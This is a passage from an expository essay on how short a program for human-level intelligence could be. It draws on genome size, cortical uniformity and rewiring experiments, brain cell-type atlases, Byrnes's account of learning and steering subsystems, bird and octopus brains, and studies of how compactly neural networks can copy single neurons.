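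Whichever estimate is best, the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes doesn't set an upper limit on the length of an intelligent program. In an interview with Live Science, the geneticist David Haussler compares the two genomes to a very long novel and a slightly edited version of it. A list of the edits is useless to someone who doesn't have the novel. Likewise, a program would need the chimpanzee's design, or a substitute for it, as well as the edits.

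### Two readings of the same number

Byrnes and Kurzweil take the small size of the genome as evidence for a compact algorithm. The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) goes further, arguing that even adult intelligence probably fits into less than 300 megabytes, excluding randomness, redundancy and personal character. The genome's size makes that figure plausible for the learning algorithm. A figure for adult intelligence would also have to include everything the person has learned, and estimates of that amount differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

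Zador starts from almost the same arithmetic but emphasises how much the genome does contain. Squirrels can leap between trees at a few months old, foals walk on the day they are born, and spiders can hunt from birth. These animals don't have time to learn such skills from scratch. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms.

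Like Kokotajlo, he thinks evolution favours innate skills because more of the young survive if they have less to learn. Learning is worthwhile when the world changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

Innate ability and learning often work together. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, while the contents of each map are learned. Zador regards evolution as an outer loop of learning, drawing on the lives of quadrillions of animals, and each animal's own learning as an inner loop. On this view, the long training of an artificial network corresponds to evolution and childhood combined.

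These examples are good evidence against a blank slate, but they don't show how many bits the innate part takes. In 2013, Hopi Hoekstra's laboratory crossed two species of deer mice and found just three regions of the genome that affect the length of the entrance tunnel, and one that affects whether the mouse digs an escape tunnel. An elaborate difference in instinct can therefore depend on a few genetic changes. The innate structure Zador describes, for every instinct a person has, must fit within the same 750 megabytes as Byrnes's learning algorithm.

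Zador also concludes that a machine with human abilities must share the brain's design principles. He argues that people define "general" intelligence so closely around what humans can do that only a machine with a similar structure could match it. This doesn't follow from the size of the genome, which is evidence that one design of limited length works. Very different designs might work too. In 2019, Zador could add that artificial networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond that, without their engineers copying the layout of the brain. He may still be right about the full range of human abilities, including physical ones, but even then the program could be shorter than many video games.

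### Growing a network from a small "genome"

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether innate skills can be encoded in so little information. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses two artificial neural networks. A large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. A much smaller one represents the genome and only generates the large network's connection strengths.

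Each neuron in the large network has a binary label that represents the molecules on its surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair of neurons sets every connection strength in the large network.

The researchers trained the two networks in turn. They let the large network practise its task for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. The small network's imperfect version became the large network's starting point for the next cycle. For the image tasks, they ran 500 of these cycles. They then measured how well the large network performed with the connection strengths the small one had generated, before any practice.

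| Task | Connection strengths and other settings in the large network | Compression | Score before practice | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to full performance | – |
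| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to full performance | – |

Guessing would score 10% on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths in the digit network, its first score fell to that level, so its success depended on how the strengths were arranged, not just on their being about the right size.

In the results for digits, each further gain in innate skill takes many more numbers. A "genome" of 613 numbers is enough for 79% accuracy, and one of 1,973 for 94%, but reaching 98% took the full 636,010. If something similar holds for animals, it makes sense for them to inherit a good rough version of a skill and make the last improvements through practice.

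According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the team works, Zador wondered whether the genome's limited capacity is what makes us so smart. The limit might preserve general patterns and drop accidental detail. The evidence for this is mixed. With ordinary training, the simulated cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed versions ran normally and adapted faster than exact copies of a fully trained network when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. A compressed network for recognizing photographs also learned to read house numbers as quickly as an exact copy did, although it inherited 92 times fewer parameters.

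But the network for handwritten digits was slightly worse than a random one at learning to recognise clothes. On the photographs, compression gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn any faster afterwards. This limitation is important because an intelligent program needs to learn well. The experiments show that a short code can hold a particular skill, but they provide much less evidence about how short the code for a good learner could be.

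Part of each compression ratio also reflects how oversized the original network was, since engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's connections with little loss of accuracy. Even the highest ratio, about 3,500, is far below the brain's 620,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that their method could compress larger networks much more, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. That shows that the labels would fit in the genome, but not that the human brain's wiring follows rules simple enough for a small network to generate it.

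Real development is also less exact than this. The small network always produces the same large one, and the researchers guided it with calculated corrections that evolution doesn't have. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grew networks from a compact code, which is closer to biology, and found an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring. But only 65 of the random networks were competent, and their connection strengths followed a different distribution, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

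### A ceiling without a floor

The genome limits the brain's innate design to hundreds of megabytes. Strictly, this limit applies to a program with unlimited running time. A program that simulated an egg molecule by molecule until it became a brain would be far too slow to use, so a practical one would have to replace the chemistry with shortcuts. These would make the program longer if thought depended on a great deal of chemical detail, but could make it shorter if most of that detail didn't matter.

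The size of the genome puts no lower limit on the length of an intelligent algorithm. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, and nobody thinks its brain needs 40 times as much design. DNA can accumulate without doing anything useful, and evolution may use long instructions where short ones would work. The shortest program for a human-level learner might be 500 megabytes long, or 50, or less than one.

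A short program can also be hard to find. The code to a safe may be only six digits long, or about 20 bits, but a burglar may have to try a million combinations. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, and the number of different programs of that length has about 60 million digits. Evolution could build on designs that already worked, but it still took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce the brain.

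## Whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm or many

A few hundred megabytes of DNA could hold one learning method that the brain uses repeatedly, or many different ones. The cerebral cortex is the natural place to look for repetition. People depend on this folded sheet of tissue, a few millimetres thick, for seeing, speaking, planning and most of the other abilities that an intelligent program would have to match. According to the hypothesis of cortical uniformity, all areas of the cortex run nearly the same learning algorithm and do different jobs mainly because they receive different signals.

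If this is right, most of the cortex's bulk adds almost nothing to the length of its design. Let U be one small unit of cortex, N the number of units, and L the large-scale plan of what connects to what. Before any learning, the length of the cortex's design is then at most about

K(U) + K(L) + log₂ N.

If each unit has a hundred neurons, a human cortex has about 160 million units, and writing down that number takes 28 bits. K(U), the length of the shortest program that describes one unit, could still be large if a single neuron does a lot of computing. If the cortex contains many kinds of unit, a program for the cortex has to describe each kind, though it can describe the parts they share only once.

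### Mountcastle's columns

In the 1950s, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from the cortex of cats. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the cortex, one neuron after another responded to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. When he pushed it in at a slant, the responses changed abruptly from one kind to another. He concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns, each of which works as a unit.

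In a 1978 essay, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all cortical columns perform the same basic operation. On this view, an area is visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and the same tissue would have processed sound if it had received signals from the ears. Nearly all of the cortex has six layers with similar types of cell, and larger mammals seem to have more of the same tissue rather than a new kind.

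Similar anatomy is fairly weak evidence for a shared algorithm, since a small change in which cells connect can change what a circuit computes. Mountcastle also didn't say exactly what the shared operation was, and Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) complain in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* that neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on what it was after forty years. Some well-known columns, such as the stripes of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, exist in some species but not in close relatives.

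### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

A more direct test is to send an area of cortex the wrong kind of signal and see how the area responds. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT did this with ferrets and published two studies in April 2000.

For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut the input from the ears to the auditory thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and destroyed one of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus instead. The researchers left the connections from the auditory thalamus to the cortex intact, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes along its usual route.

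In a normal visual cortex, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular tilt. Neurons with the same preference sit together in patches. The patches meet at points called pinwheels, and the preferred tilt turns through every angle around each point. When the ferrets were grown, Sharma and colleagues showed them striped patterns at different angles and measured tiny changes in the light reflected by the active cortex. The auditory cortex had developed patches and pinwheels too.

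| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to striped patterns | Yes | Yes | None |
| How sharply neurons prefer one tilt | Sharply | About the same | – |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Patches of neurons linked to one injection site | 12 | 12 | 4 |

The last row comes from injecting a tracer that travels back along nerve fibres and marks the neurons that connect to the injection site. Visual input had thus changed the wiring within the auditory cortex, which the surgeons never touched. The new map was cruder than a normal one, with larger, less regularly arranged patches. The comparison of maps also used only four rewired ferrets and three normal ones.

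The companion study tested whether the animals could use these signals to see. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained each ferret, using the normal side, to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. They then showed a light in the part of the visual field that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went to the spout for light.

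*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the checks that followed. Destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side made little difference, so the animals weren't relying on leftover visual pathways. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex made them much worse at detecting the light but not sound. The auditory cortex was therefore necessary for this simple kind of sight.

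The rewired ferrets could tell wide stripes from narrow ones, but they saw less detail than they would have through the normal pathway. Nielsen writes in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* that the tests covered only "very gross aspects of vision". MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'* quotes Sur as saying that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate". According to Bioprocess Online (2000), Sur told Reuters that other areas could replace a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice". Georgia State University, where the co-author Sarah Pallas later worked, reports that her laboratory found the rewired cortex also handled its remaining auditory input less well.

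The poor eyesight is weak evidence against uniformity, because the auditory cortex received poor input. Most of the fibres that reached it came from a different class of retinal cell from those that mainly supply the visual cortex. Even a perfect copy of the visual cortex might have produced poor vision from that input.

A larger problem is that sight and hearing are a favourable pair to test, because both areas have to find patterns in detailed sensory signals. Marcus and colleagues point out that nobody had reported sending visual signals to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning. They also doubt that such rewiring would work there, because the growing fibres in the ferrets partly followed chemical cues that the visual and auditory areas share. So the experiments are good evidence that two sensory areas learn in a similar way, but they leave open whether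 planning uses the same method.

### Takeover and shared methods

Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds evidence from blind people who find their way around by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely with cortex that sighted people use for vision. If the same cortex can learn either job, the two jobs probably don't need separate innate programs.

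Makin and Krakauer think that such cases show much less flexibility than people suppose. A region of the "visual" cortex may already respond weakly to touch or sound in sighted people, and blindness may just strengthen that response. Activity on a scan also doesn't prove that the region contributes anything. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. But the pulses impaired reading more there than over the area that handles touch from the reading hand, so it's doubtful that they were disrupting touch at all.

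They also discuss babies who have strokes around the time of birth. If any area could take over any job, these babies should recover well, but most have lifelong disabilities. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the cortex, which language usually depends on most. These children use the matching areas on the right, which already help with language in healthy people.

This is a strong case against the idea that cortex can take on any function at any time, but a weaker one against a shared learning algorithm. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by proposing, as Sur's group had, that the visual and auditory areas perform the same standard operations on whatever signals they get. This would make the cortex uniform, at least across those two areas. Poor recovery after strokes doesn't refute a shared algorithm either. A stroke also damages the fibres that carry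 signals between areas, and the surviving cortex is already busy with other tasks, so it could fail to take over the lost function even if every area learned in the same way.

### Ten kinds of computation

Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains a varied set of building blocks, which they compare to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their provisional list has ten kinds of computation, including recognising patterns, holding something in working memory, putting events in order, and directing information from one area to another.

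One item on the list is variable binding, which means temporarily attaching a value to a role. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a listener has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser in the first and chased in the second. A system that only registers which words are present can't tell the sentences apart. Marcus and colleagues describe several ways in which neurons might bind variables. In one, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex acts as an address that determines which other part stores the word. In another, the neurons for the role and the word fire in the same rhythm. Nobody knows which of these the brain uses, if any.

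They also list physical differences between areas. Pyramidal neurons have up to 23 times as many spines (the small bumps where synapses form) in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual cortex. The most common type of interneuron (a neuron that acts mainly on its neighbours) also differs between the two areas. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger, which may help the area retain information after the stimulus has gone.

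These differences make strict uniformity hard to believe, but many of them could be different settings of one algorithm, which would add little to the length of the program. A widely used map divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. If each area has its own value for 100 settings, at one byte per value, all the differences together take up 18 kilobytes. If variable binding requires a circuit that pattern recognition doesn't have, the program also has to describe that circuit. But a description of even ten such circuits would be tiny compared with a list of the cortex's connections.

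The way the cortex develops also fits the idea that its areas are variations on a common plan. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (2017) describes the cortex as starting out as a uniform layered sheet. Chemical signals then spread across the sheet in gradients that roughly mark each cell's position, and neural activity helps form the finer features of each area. Gradients need few instructions to mark many positions. Two at right angles, each with ten levels that cells can distinguish, are enough for a hundred.

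Another argument for separate innate programs is that the same functions turn up in the same places in everybody, which Cannell admits seems to count strongly against him. But reading also has a regular place, even though it is too recent to have its own innate program. Literate people recognise written words with an area in much the same spot on the left side of the brain, whether they read English or Chinese. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. Each child's brain connections at five predicted where the reading area would later appear. A function can therefore settle in a predictable place because of what that place connects to. The large-scale plan of connections is still part of the innate design, and it may be long.

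### Where the cell types are

Recent counts of cell types suggest that the brain as a whole is far more varied than the cortex. Biologists now sort brain cells by measuring which genes are active in each one and grouping cells with similar patterns. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (2023) sorted about four million cells into 34 broad classes and divided these in stages into 5,322 clusters. A separate project found 5,030 clusters. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (2025) reports that the two projects agreed closely on which regions have more clusters, with a correlation of 0.91, even though they sampled different numbers of cells from each region.

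The upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, has relatively few types of neuron, though these differ greatly from one another. The lower part has many more. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023) reports the second project, which found the greatest diversity in the midbrain, the hindbrain and the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that controls such things as hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* (2023) reports a similar pattern in marmosets, which are small monkeys. Their hypothalamus and brainstem also have a great variety of cells, but the project sampled only small portions of these two regions, so it can't give a full count of their cell types.

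Humans probably have thousands of cell types as well. *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*, a conference report, describes an atlas of over 3.3 million cells from about a hundred places in three adult human brains. The atlas sorts the cells into 31 broad groups and then divides those groups further.

The exact totals depend heavily on method. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* (2024) covers one family of neurons in the cortex, which researchers first divided into three types and then into six. The number of proposed types has kept doubling or tripling from one study to the next. Two types may also perform the same computation even if their cells differ in which genes are active.

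Thousands of types sounds like a lot of design, but a list of them is fairly short. If it takes 500 genetic switches, each on or off, to define a type, then 5,322 types take

5,322 × 500 ≈ 2.7 million bits,

or about a third of a megabyte. The rules for wiring the types together would take more. What the atlases add is a clue about where the innate detail is. A small, old part of the brain seems to have more than its share of it, and the huge cortex less.

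### A learner and its guiding signals

This is roughly what one would expect from Byrnes's account of the brain. Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2014 case for many cortical computations, explains and largely supports the account in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum (a deep brain structure that helps select actions). The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and produces the signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns.

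Byrnes holds that the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first, like those of an artificial network with random connection strengths, and become useful only through learning. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he distinguishes this from the ordinary claim that the brain is plastic, which means only that something in the brain can undergo a lasting change. A video game also changes its record of the player's health and possessions, but it doesn't learn how to play. Learning from scratch is also compatible with plenty of innate structure, including the learning rule, the cortex's overall wiring and everything in the steering subsystem. The skills in Zador's examples of newborn animals would mostly belong to the steering subsystem.

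The claim is controversial. Byrnes expects neuroscientists who model the brain as a network of simple learning units to agree with it, and most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides and Tooby, to oppose it. Others think evolution has in effect already trained the cortex, so a newborn starts with useful connection strengths and adjusts them. Byrnes rejects this view too.

A learner with no guidance would have no reason to learn one thing before another. Evolution can't guide it with a reward for having grandchildren, because that reward would come too late to learn from. Instead, in Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem rewards things that usually lead to grandchildren, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. To do this, it needs its own sensory processing. Part of this happens in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure whose mostly innate circuits detect movement,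 faces and threats before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

The hard part is explaining how innate signals come to respond to things our ancestors never encountered. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but no gene can encode the concept of an admired scientist. The cortex learns the concept, and the steering subsystem can't be wired in advance to the neurons that will represent it.

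Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem, using activity in the learning subsystem as its evidence. A simple rule shows how this could work. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the activity of different neurons, w₁, w₂ and so on the strengths of their connections to the assessor, and s the innate signal. The assessor's prediction is

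p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

and after each event, every connection changes by

η(s − p)xᵢ,

where η sets the speed of learning. A connection therefore gets stronger if its neuron was active when the signal was larger than the prediction, and weaker if its neuron was active when the signal was smaller.

Suppose a baby laughs when somebody tickles her on the sofa. One neuron in her cortex is active when a hand approaches and another when she is on the sofa. Both connections start at zero, and η is one half. The first tickle (s = 1) raises both to 0.5. Later she sits on the sofa and nobody tickles her (s = 0), so the sofa connection falls to 0.25. Another tickle raises the hand connection to 0.625 and the sofa connection to 0.375. If the two events keep alternating, the hand connection tends toward 1 and the sofa connection toward 0. The assessor then predicts laughter as soon as it gets the signal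 for an approaching hand. Nothing in her genes describes jokes, but when she is older the same process could link laughter to a joke.

The steering subsystem can then use the prediction as an input, which lets a learned idea trigger an innate response. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors that predict signals such as "I'm about to cry" as well as how rewarding a thought is.

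Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated, but he gives some evidence that animals learn from specialised internal signals. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons change their firing according to how close each note comes to the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals fade, so it performs the song without revising it. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the flies learn associations. Both examples support the idea of many guiding signals, but they don't show that the human cortex starts out random.

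Part of the dispute between uniformity and diversity is then about where the diversity lies. Two areas with the same learning algorithm will develop differently if one gets a signal for success in movement and the other gets a signal about faces. In 2016 Marblestone proposed that different parts of the cortex might each have their own training signals. These signals could produce differences that look like separate programs in an adult, but a programmer would still have to include the signals.

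### Whether ability depends on the guiding signals

If each of a thousand guiding signals takes a thousand lines of code, they add up to a million lines, or 40 megabytes. That could easily be longer than the learning algorithm, so the length of an intelligent program depends on whether it needs them all.

One answer is that they mostly determine what people want. Kokotajlo suggested something similar about much of the brain's complexity. Byrnes thinks a cortex without steering could still learn to predict its sensory input, and so build a model of the world. Programmers of such a machine could write whatever reward they liked. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned to play Go at a superhuman level with little more guidance than whether it had won.

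The other answer is that a program with no reward doesn't do anything useful. Byrnes points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever. Even with a reward, Go is an unusually easy case because every game soon ends in a clear result, whereas people get no daily score for understanding the world better.

Some guiding signals look very much like part of how people acquire abilities. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman of how a baby might learn where other people are looking. The model starts with an innate detector for events in which one moving thing makes another move. Hands usually cause such events, so the detector provides examples from which the learner can work out what hands look like. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so a learner that can find both hands and faces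 can learn to tell where somebody is looking. One short innate rule thus saves the learner a great deal of trial and error in acquiring an ability that helps it to imitate people and work out what they are thinking about.

More data might make the rule unnecessary. Language models never had such a detector, but they learned from text by people who had already decided what was worth noticing and writing down. Human guiding signals therefore shaped what these models learned, even though nobody put the signals into the program. A learner without human examples might need more of these signals built in.

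A body seems less essential. Byrnes mentions Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author and poet who was quadriplegic all his life. So learning to think doesn't depend on years of handling objects, though Nolan had the usual human senses and people who talked to him. If an intelligent program needs curiosity, attention to people and a way to judge progress, but not the signals for mating or keeping warm, then 50 signals might be enough. At a thousand lines of code each, they would take up two megabytes.

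### Birds, mammals and octopuses

All of this concerns mammalian brains. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and birds have no six-layered cortex. In its place they have the pallium, a region made up mostly of clumps of neurons. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. A raven's pallium has about 1.2 billion neurons, as many as the cortex of some monkeys, in a brain that weighs around 14 grams.

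Anatomists have found more order in the bird pallium than they once expected. In 2020 Onur Güntürkün's group traced nerve fibres in pigeons and barn owls and found that those in the sensory areas run in two directions at right angles, much like the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals might have inherited this arrangement from their common ancestor or evolved it separately.

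Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly support separate evolution, at least for the excitatory neurons that carry signals through these circuits. Fernando García-Moreno's group in the Basque Country compared embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. The group found that the neurons of similar sensory circuits formed at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, and concluded that the circuits evolved their similarities independently. Henrik Kaessmann's laboratory in Heidelberg found that chickens share most of their types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory types have diverged, though some excitatory neurons in one part of the bird pallium resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Stein Aerts's laboratory in Leuven found the same resemblance in the stretches of DNA that switch genes on.

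So the circuits seem to have evolved twice, but partly from the same components. Both lineages also inherited neurons, adjustable synapses, dopamine and a hypothalamus. The fact that both have these features is weak evidence that intelligence requires them, because neither lineage had to evolve them independently.

If several different mechanisms M₁, M₂ and so on can perform the same function F, then, apart from the fixed cost of a simulator,

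K(F) ≤ the smallest of K(M₁), K(M₂), …

Each new way of producing the same ability can therefore lower the upper bound on the complexity that ability requires, but can't raise it. It also weakens the claim that one particular design is necessary. Crows solve difficult problems without a six-layered cortex, so either the layers' contribution isn't essential to that kind of intelligence or a different arrangement can provide it.

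Two lineages may arrive at similar circuits because few designs work, or because that design is easy to reach from the parts their ancestor had. Eyes suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, because a lens is a good way to form a sharp image. But the nerve fibres in a human eye pass in front of the retina and leave a blind spot, while those in an octopus's eye run behind it, a difference that is an accident of history. If neuroscientists found the same learning rule in animals whose common ancestor lacked it, the rule would be a good candidate for something that evolved more than once because it works well, as the lens did.

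Octopuses may be the best place to look, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and it can learn to open a jar or find its way through a maze. But neither octopuses nor crows learn anything like human language, so a design that accounted for everything they can do might still lack something people need.

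## How much biological detail the function depends on

Birds, octopuses and mammals arrange their neurons differently, but every neuron is itself a complex cell. It has thousands of synapses, branching input fibres called dendrites, and many kinds of molecular channel that let charged atoms in and out. If an intelligent program had to represent all of this, it might need to be longer than the brain's wiring rules suggest. One way to test whether the detail is needed is to leave some of it out of a simulation and see whether the simulation still performs its task.

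If a model leaves out a biological detail and still does the job, then programs for that job don't need the detail. We learn less when the model fails, because a different design might have worked without it.

### Copying a single neuron

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron, a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. Beniaguev (2023) reprints this work in the thesis *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. The neuron model solves thousands of equations to calculate the voltage throughout the cell's dendrites. The researchers sent it random signals through more than a thousand inputs and collected over 200 hours of simulated activity. The artificial networks then had to predict from the recent inputs whether the cell fired in each millisecond and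 what the voltage was in its cell body.

The score for firing is the chance that the network rates a random moment when the cell fired higher than a random moment when it didn't. Guessing scores 50%, and the pass mark was 99.1%. For comparison, the researchers also copied a much simpler model neuron, which only adds up its inputs, with the effect of each fading over time, and fires when the total is high enough.

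| Neuron to copy | Network that passed | Input history it used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple adding neuron | One unit | 80 milliseconds | 99.7% |
| Detailed pyramidal cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 153 milliseconds | 99.1% |
| The same cell without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 43 milliseconds | 99.1% |

Other networks, with between five and eight layers, also passed the test on the full cell. Most of this depth was needed because of a single kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor. It passes much current only if a signal arrives when the voltage around it is already raised. Neighbouring synapses help to raise that voltage, so the effect of each signal depends on their activity. When the researchers removed these receptors, they adjusted the rate of input so that the cell still fired as often as before.

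The number of layers a copy needs also depends on how exact it has to be. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that two layers could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but such early work aimed only to predict average firing rates. Predicting every spike to the millisecond is harder. But *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the 2021 networks came close to their best performance with four layers, so the range of five to eight partly reflects how much accuracy the researchers required.

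The seven-layer network had 9.2 million parameters. Beniaguev and his co-authors warned that this was only an upper bound, but thought it might be fairly tight. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* that it was loose, by copying the same cell to the same standard with 53,000 parameters, and then with about 8,000. Their network keeps a small set of memories that fade over tens of milliseconds, and the smaller version also adds up neighbouring synapses in groups, as a branch of a dendrite might. An inductive bias closer to how a neuron works made the description more than a thousand times shorter.

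At 32 bits per number, 8,000 numbers take up 32 kilobytes. If each of the roughly 5,000 cell types in a mouse's brain needed its own description of that length, the descriptions would total 160 megabytes, much less than the human genome can hold.

### Are human neurons special?

Ido Aizenbud and colleagues at the same university compared human and rat neurons in a study published in July 2026. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, the university's announcement, presents the results as a sign that human intelligence may depend partly on the power of individual cells and not only on their number. The researchers trained networks of a fixed size, with three layers, to copy 24 detailed neuron models. *FCI neuron TCNs*, their page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the formula they used to turn a network's score A into an index of the neuron's complexity:

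index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A)) / 2.

A neuron's index is 0 if the network copies it with a score of 99.9%, and 1 if the score is 90%. Human neurons were harder to copy. An abstract of the work, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes this mainly to the larger surface and different branching of their dendrites, and to their NMDA receptors, which in these models are denser and respond more sharply to voltage.

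In experiments on living cells, Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) found that the large local signals that depend on NMDA receptors are less common in human neurons than in rodent neurons, apparently because human dendrites are wider. A human neuron could still be harder to copy overall than a rodent neuron, but this finding makes it less clear that NMDA receptors are the reason.

Difficulty of copying is also an imperfect measure of computing power. If a neuron ignored its inputs and fired at random, it would compute nothing, and any network copying it could only guess at its output. Yet with A at 50%, its index would be 1.35, well above that of a neuron copied with a score of 90%. The index also depends on the kind of network used for copying, which made a thousandfold difference to the size of the earlier copies.

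All these networks imitate computer models of neurons, which are themselves inexact. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) found that, for several types of human neuron, networks generally differed less from the models than the models did from recordings of real cells. So making a network match its model more closely may not make it much more like the real neuron.

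### Doing the neuron's job

A part that replaces a neuron in a circuit only has to keep the circuit working. This can take far less information than copying the neuron, because a copy has to reproduce every spike, even those that make no difference to the rest of the brain.

A small circuit in crabs and lobsters shows how much less. It produces the rhythm that moves food through part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a three-neuron version of it more than 20 million times, with different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 2% of the combinations produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these were very unlike one another. Identifying one particular combination out of 20 million takes

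log₂ 20,000,000 ≈ 24 bits,

but if one in fifty works, narrowing the choice down to those that do takes only

log₂ 50 ≈ 6 bits.

The other 18 bits describe a particular animal's circuit and have no effect on whether it can digest its dinner.

Neurons may still be complicated because one complex cell can sometimes replace a few simple ones. For example, some human dendrites can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single unit that only adds its inputs can't do this, but a network of simple units can.

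Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, held the number of adjustable parameters in a network fixed and traded the number of units against the complexity of each unit. On two tasks, adding pairs of spoken digits and predicting the next character in Wikipedia articles, the best networks had units of intermediate complexity. Quadrupling the number of parameters changed the best network for the Wikipedia task from 512 units with 15 internal memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each.

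This suggests that elaborate neurons evolved for good reason, and that AI engineers may be wrong to use such simple ones. It doesn't suggest that a learner has to be long, because the equations for one of these units fit in five lines, every unit follows the same equations, and their numerical values are set by training. A more complicated neuron therefore makes the learner only slightly longer, though it adds a lot to the learned content.

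### A fly's brain with the simplest neurons

A harsher test is to discard nearly everything about the neurons except how they connect. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) does this for the brain of an adult fruit fly, using a wiring diagram that other researchers had built from electron microscope images. The simulation has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. An older fly simulation, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had only 20,089 neurons, with connections guessed from the cells' shapes, and modeled only a resting brain.

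Every neuron in the newer model obeys the same two equations. If v is its voltage above the resting level and g is the input it is receiving, then

dv/dt = (g − v)/T and dg/dt = −g/τ,

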